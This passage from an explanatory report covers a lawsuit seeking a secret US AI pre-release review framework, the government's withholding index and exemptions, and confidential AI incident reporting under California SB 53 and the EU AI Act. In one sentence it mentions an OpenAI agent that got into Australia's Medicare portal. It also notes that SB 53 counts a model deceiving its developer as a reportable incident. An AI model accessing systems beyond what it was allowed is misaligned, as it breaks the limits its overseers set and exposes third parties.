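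In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy requested the framework's text and records showing its legal basis and which companies were taking part or being considered. It also requested records on the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws found with AI.

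To make its request hard to refuse, the group left out the classified benchmark and the thresholds, and sent no request to the NSA. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) relied on the White House official's suggestion in August that the framework was unclassified. According to the complaint, neither the public nor Congress had seen the rules, though the group might not know about private briefings.

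Three weeks later, no agency had produced a record. ONCD had replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The office may be slow with requests in general. America First Legal, a conservative group, had already sued the office's director in February over an unrelated request (America First Legal's *Complaint* (2026)).

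Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and respond by September 30. It argued that the request was urgent because each new model goes through the secret review before anyone can examine the rules. It also wanted the records released before Congress decided whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and GOLD EAGLE depends on that protection.

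By September 15, OSTP had released 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, got a copy from Protect Democracy and found it almost entirely redacted. He reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that it showed almost nothing beyond the involvement of Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer.

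Also on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both programs. It dropped records of which AI developers take part in the reviews, so even a complete victory in court might not produce a list of them.

On October 30, ONCD refused to release the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came "despite an agreement" the administration had made with Protect Democracy in September. The group's lawyer had said in mid-September that she expected to agree on a production schedule. If the agreement was only a schedule, ONCD may have complied with it, because agencies that agree to a response deadline usually keep the right to claim exemptions.

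The letter came with an index, which courts expect an agency to provide so that a requester can challenge each refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the entries:

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
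| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index itself shows that messages about trusted partners began five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were choosing who got early access before they had final rules for it. ONCD also cited the draft order as the record that covers the legal authority for both programs. That draft, from nine days before the president signed the order, is the only document the four agencies identified on this point, though the search may have missed a fuller analysis by lawyers. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

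### How the exemptions might fare in court

Exemption 1 is the government's best argument, because judges rarely overrule officials on whether a disclosure would harm national security. The official's anonymous remark to a reporter in August weakens that argument. A court probably wouldn't treat the remark as an official release, but a judge could ask when the framework was classified and at what level. If officials classified the framework after August 7, the classification order required a senior official to take part in the decision.

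ONCD's letter also uses the phrase "grave damage", which matches none of the classification order's three levels. This may just be loose drafting.

Exemption 3 depends here on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which Protect Democracy wanted Congress to debate with access to the records. The law exempts from disclosure cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. It seems a poor fit for most of the framework, because the government wrote the framework. It may fit the trusted-partner messages slightly better, because ONCD says the names came from lists companies submitted, but a customer list is not obviously a threat indicator.

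Exemption 5 protects advice given before a decision, which clearly includes the draft order from May. The framework is harder to withhold on that ground, because a White House official called it final and the government then briefed companies on it. The government can also claim a separate privilege for presidential communications, which sometimes protects final documents. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, which officials had circulated widely inside the government but refused to publish. That case resembles this one, but one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another.

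FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. ONCD said it could release nothing from any of the 60 pages. That is hard to believe for the framework, which presumably repeats some of the order's public terms, such as the 30-day limit. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether any part of them must be released.

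In early November, Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the documents it had reviewed, and no later decision seems to be public. A ruling on the exemptions could take a year or more, and the losing side can appeal. The agencies took twelve weeks to answer the August 7 request in full, which is quick by FOIA standards. During that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

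The reported transfer of CAISSI officials to the White House should not by itself put their records outside FOIA. The law doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, but it does cover ONCD and OSTP, the two offices the officials would report to. However, officials there might find it easier to claim that a document was a communication with the president.

### What a legislator and an editor could not do

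Protect Democracy supported its motion with sworn statements from people who wanted the records. Two of them, a state senator and a journalist, explained in detail how the secrecy affected their work.

Josh Becker represents part of Silicon Valley in the California State Senate. The state legislature was about to vote on SB 813, a bill to create a commission and designate independent organizations that would verify AI systems against voluntary safety standards. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026), Becker described three problems:

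- Legislators could not decide whether the state's standards should copy, add to or depart from the federal ones, because none of them could read the federal ones.
- Federal officials had suggested that state AI laws might conflict with federal policy, so the legislature risked a legal fight over a framework that it had not seen.
- Constituents asked him whether the government might again cut off a California company's models at about ninety minutes' notice, as it had done to Anthropic in June, and he could not fully answer.

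State legislators have less access than any member of Congress, and none of their committees receives NSA briefings. A 2010 executive order made governors eligible for classified information, and the Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for other state officials, but those usually go to people in policing and emergency management. If the framework was unclassified, a clearance would not have helped Becker, because the government was choosing whom to show it to.

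His first complaint is the strongest, although the two sets of rules may overlap less than he feared. SB 813 could cover models' autonomous behavior as well as cybersecurity, while the federal benchmark covers only cyber abilities and the framework reportedly excludes open models. California was also able to legislate without seeing the framework, and that autumn it enacted a process for validating AI auditors.

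The framework might not have answered the question about another shutdown, because the June directive rested on export controls, which the government can use whether or not a company joins voluntary reviews. Becker's constituents needed the government's reasons for that directive.

Justin Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit news site Tech Policy Press, said that his staff had reported on classified programs but never on unclassified government rules whose details only a few private parties could see. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), he explained that reporters could not check officials' statements against the text of the rules, or tell readers which companies were taking part and why. He also wanted to investigate whether access had gone to political insiders or donors. He did not claim that it had, but said journalists had no way to find out.

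Reporters did learn some of the framework's contents from unnamed sources. According to a Politico report relayed by Campus Technology, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented jointly on a draft, asking that developers stay free to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on different groups of users, without government interference, and the White House agreed. If this is right, three companies read the rules early enough to change them, a chance other people affected by the rules did not have. Reporters still have to rely on someone's description to learn how far the concession goes. Hendrix pointed out that the people who have read the framework are under pressure to keep it confidential, so even good sources are a weak substitute for the seven-page text.

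Both men gave statements supporting one side of a lawsuit, and neither could show what the records would have revealed. But their account of what they lacked matches the public record, and the government could have solved most of the problem by posting one short document.

### Company filings that only officials read

Some newer laws require AI developers to report risks to officials, and the same laws protect those reports from public disclosure. The rules themselves are public, so anyone can look up who must file, what they must file and when.

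California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

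Developers send two other kinds of report only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

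Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law.

The internal-use summaries cover the period before a model's release, when the public and the federal government know least about it. An emergency management office in Sacramento may therefore regularly receive information that no federal agency can demand about undisclosed models. The usefulness of this information depends on the companies, because they write the assessments and the office gets only summaries.

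The incident reports are likely to miss much, because the law's definition mostly requires a death or an injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it.

The law lets the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, after weighing the security risks. California's legislators could therefore learn more about a company's accidents than about the federal framework. Starting in 2027, the office must also publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

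The argument for confidential reporting is that companies will be more candid. Aviation has used this approach since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports of their own mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA, which removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Readers learn far more from these accounts than they would from a yearly total. But there are so few large AI companies that people could often guess which one a detailed account described.

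Similarly, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model above its computation threshold. The Commission's AI Office receives the incident reports and can demand technical documents and access to the models. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. Developers who sign it also send the AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk.

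The public gets much less. Officials who handle these documents have to protect trade secrets and security interests. Under the code, developers publish a summary of a model report only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive parts. Anyone can ask the Commission for its documents under the EU's access law, but the Commission can refuse requests in order to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favors release.

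The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, which would be the European equivalent of a public list of covered frontier models. It also creates a panel of independent scientists who can warn the AI Office about a model. The panel's members must keep secrets too, but the rules on their selection and powers are public. If the AI Office concludes that a model is too dangerous, the Commission can order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Customers would notice a withdrawal even without seeing the report behind it.
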